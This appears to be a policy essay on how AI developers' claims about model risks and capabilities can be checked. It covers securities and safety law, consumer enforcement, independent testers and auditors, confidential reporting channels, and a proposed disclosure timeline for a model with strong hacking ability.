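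Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had said too much or too little. Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the danger a good deal (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both views are defensible, because the warnings are extreme but the widely quoted ones give no probabilities. Amodei has personally put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

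A court probably wouldn't require Amodei's figure in a prospectus, because it is an opinion. A judge did fault Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, for omitting the size of a risk, but the missing figure was an existing gap between the profit margins on its products. According to Cooley's *Special Note Regarding Forward-Looking Statements*, beginning a statement with "we believe" can help shield a company as long as the company really holds the belief.

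Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This would fill a gap, because a company's risk factors cover harm to other people mainly when it would hurt the business. But if the warnings in the second prospectus were unquantified, they would be no easier to check than those in the first.

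### Safety and consumer law

California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. This covers exaggeration as well as concealment. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a developer that exaggerated a lesser hacking skill would not break the law. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most honest mistakes.

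The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its October rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much in about six and a half minutes, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

SB 53 does more to prevent developers from hiding risks. When large developers release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They may remove details for security reasons, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

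Reports to regulators can also expose false statements to investors. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) gives the example of Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact, but regulators' records showed otherwise. Investors sued. The first important ruling came in March 2025, 17 months after the accident, when a judge compared the two accounts and let key claims proceed.

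The judge also found that Cruise's claim to be "fully driverless" was too vague to be false, but that investors could sue over its claim of "Level 4 autonomy" because that term has a technical definition. If a listed AI developer tells investors its model is "High" risk under a published framework, a court might likewise be able to check the claim against that framework. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, which is harder to measure against a standard. That is sensible legal advice, but developers who follow it will make their claims harder to check.

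Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice report to the European Commission's AI Office on their riskiest models, normally by release. They also report serious incidents, within 2 days for a serious disruption of essential services and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The full reports go to officials, and developers publish summaries only if that helps to manage the risk. The code can therefore stop a developer from hiding a danger from its regulator, but it may not help an investor judge a public claim.

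The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims to American customers. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate. Workado agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support. The FTC's current investigation is much broader. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Other developers may keep fewer written records if they think being open about incidents attracts subpoenas.

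| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | In force, with added duties for Anthropic since it listed | Several cases over false claims to use AI, none known over exaggerated danger |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026; incident reports due within 15 days | No known penalty; watchdog complaints against OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; incident reports due within 72 hours | None yet |
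| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 | No known fine under the general-purpose rules |
| US consumer law | In force | Orders against smaller AI sellers; no announced charges against Anthropic or OpenAI |

A developer can also avoid reporting a danger by keeping its managers from hearing about it. Pao and colleagues describe a new Connecticut law that makes this harder by requiring large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous staff warnings about catastrophic risk. An executive who has received those summaries can't easily claim ignorance after an accident.

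### What decides the worth of an outside test

A quick test deters exaggeration better than a lawsuit. Suppose a false claim would earn a developer $200 million a year for as long as people believed it. If a tester disproved it after six days, the time Britain's AI Security Institute took to publish on Mythos Preview, the developer would have earned about $3 million. If nobody disproved it until a court ruled after 17 months, the developer would have earned about $280 million.

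Testing is less effective at stopping developers from hiding dangerous capabilities, because they choose which models to submit. Trump's June order makes the 30 days of early government access voluntary for developers, and Anthropic has already declined to give the British institute a new model.

The terms of access determine how much a tester can find. A week with a model is enough to confirm that it has a capability, but rarely enough to rule one out. Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. They also need an exact version number, because a developer can improve a model without renaming it, as Anthropic did within weeks with Mythos Preview.

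Outside testers' right to publish matters just as much. Suppose developers make one claim about each of 100 models, and 30 of the claims are wrong. Outsiders test a representative 50 of the models and find 35 sound claims and 15 wrong ones. If developers can block unfavourable reports and always do, the public sees only the 35 confirmations. Each published report is accurate, but a reader who relied on them would think that developers are always right. Of the claims about the 65 models without a published report, 30 are wrong, or 46%.

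A public register of tests would fix much of this. If testers listed each test before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, readers would notice the 15 tests that never produced a report. The developer could still remove dangerous details, but it would attract attention if it withheld a whole result.

The auditors promised under the White House Accord will probably not test companies' claims about what their models can do. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, with minimum standards for those controls to follow by 31 January. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits, and none of the listed commitments is to publish an auditor's findings. An auditor could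 confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing its claims about its model.

Companies that choose and pay their auditors tend to get lenient ones. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid these auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Pollution readings are easier to repeat than judgments about AI safety, so AI auditors may have even more room for leniency.

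Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Of the measures in this section, this is the best protection against a company hiding its models, because the evaluators could see ones it hasn't announced. But they would depend on the company's goodwill every day, so they would need a guaranteed right to publish.

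### Confidential channels

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed an early-warning system for AI abilities with both helpful and harmful uses. Developers, outside testers and anyone else who found evidence of such an ability would report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass serious ones to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. Some reports would be voluntary, and the law could require others.

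The proposal is modeled on how security researchers report software flaws privately, so that the maker can fix them before attackers find out. An AI capability is harder to handle because nobody can fix every system that a model good at hacking could attack. But a few months' notice would give banks time to hire staff, or software makers time to clear a backlog of repairs. The Treasury clearinghouse in the June executive order would do part of this, though it deals with individual flaws rather than with what models can do.

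Confidential reporting mainly discourages developers from hiding hazards. In Ding's model, developers report more hazards when their rivals can't see the reports. Confidentiality does little against exaggeration unless the coordinator has staff who can rerun the tests, because officials can't ask outside critics about a claim they have promised to keep secret. If the developer is publicly listed, anyone who reads a report may also learn inside information that would move the share price, and the law generally forbids them to trade on it.

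The Cryptography Incident Review Group needed secrecy for only about two weeks. Its assessment came out with Anthropic's lattice papers, so an honest result was less likely to be exaggerated. But rumours about broken encryption grew during those two weeks.

Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. Suppose each person who knows one has a 1% chance of hinting at it in any month. A panel of 21 then has about a 90% chance of keeping quiet for two weeks, while a group of 100 has only a 37% chance of keeping quiet for a month. Moving the internet to new encryption takes years and involves thousands of people, so nobody can rely on secrecy throughout. Secrecy can still give the most exposed organisations a head start.

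Developers should therefore have a statement ready before they brief anyone widely. It could say whether ordinary users need to do anything, who has checked the finding and when more information will come. It shouldn't list the systems that are safe, because attackers would then work out which ones are not. Reporting security findings on a regular schedule would also help, because a quiet fortnight would then prompt fewer rumours. Microsoft, for example, releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so customers read little into its silence on other days.

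A finding that endangers no system in use needs only enough secrecy for reviewers to catch the obvious errors.

### Announcing a new hacking ability

Suppose a listed developer has a model that finds and exploits software flaws much better than its predecessor. It says the model has found 1,000 serious flaws, most of which have not been fixed. No existing law requires everything below, but a developer could do all of it without helping attackers much.

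On the first day it should publish:

- A claim that a test could disprove, with an exact version number. For example, the model took over a simulated company network, with no active defenders, in 24 of 40 attempts.
- The budget for each attempt, any human help, whether the safeguards were on, and the older model's score on the same test. The number of attempts matters a great deal. With 24 successes in 40, the true rate is probably between 43% and 75%, while 6 in 10 would leave it anywhere from 26% to 88%.
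- How many of the 1,000 flaws a person has confirmed, how many led to a working exploit, and how many the software makers have repaired.
- A cryptographic hash of each unpublished flaw report, so that the developer can't change the report later. It should add a long random string to the text first. Readers guessed the title behind Hoskinson's hash, and they couldn't have done so with a random string attached.
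- The names of the outside testers, who pays them, when they started, and whether the developer can block their reports.

Testers should privately receive the model with and without its safeguards, enough computing power to use it properly, and complete records of the developer's own tests, including the failures. They should also receive the full list of claimed software flaws and check a random sample. If 45 out of 50 sampled flaws prove real, probably between 78% and 97% of the whole list is real. A small team can check 50 flaws far faster than 1,000, and random selection prevents the developer from steering testers toward its best examples. Each maker of affected software needs details only of the flaws in its own products.

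| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the announcement | Testers get the model and list their tests in a public register, under a codename if necessary |
| Announcement, after the stock market closes | The developer publishes its evidence, with the testers' first results if they are ready |
| Within 7 days | Testers publish their first results if they haven't already |
| Within 30 days | Testers publish a full report, and the developer corrects any error as prominently as it made the claim |
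| 90 days after a software maker hears of a flaw | The developer publishes the flaw report and the random string, so that anyone can check the hash |

The 90-day deadline follows that of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws and allows another 30 days for users to install a repair. Flaws in power stations or medical devices may need longer, since their operators can't restart them whenever they like. In that case the developer should publish a new date and let an outside tester confirm that the delay is reasonable.

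A claim about biological weapons would need different disclosure rules. The developer could still publish the number of volunteers, the comparison group and both groups' success rates on the day it makes the claim, but the testers should never release the protocols or the model's answers.
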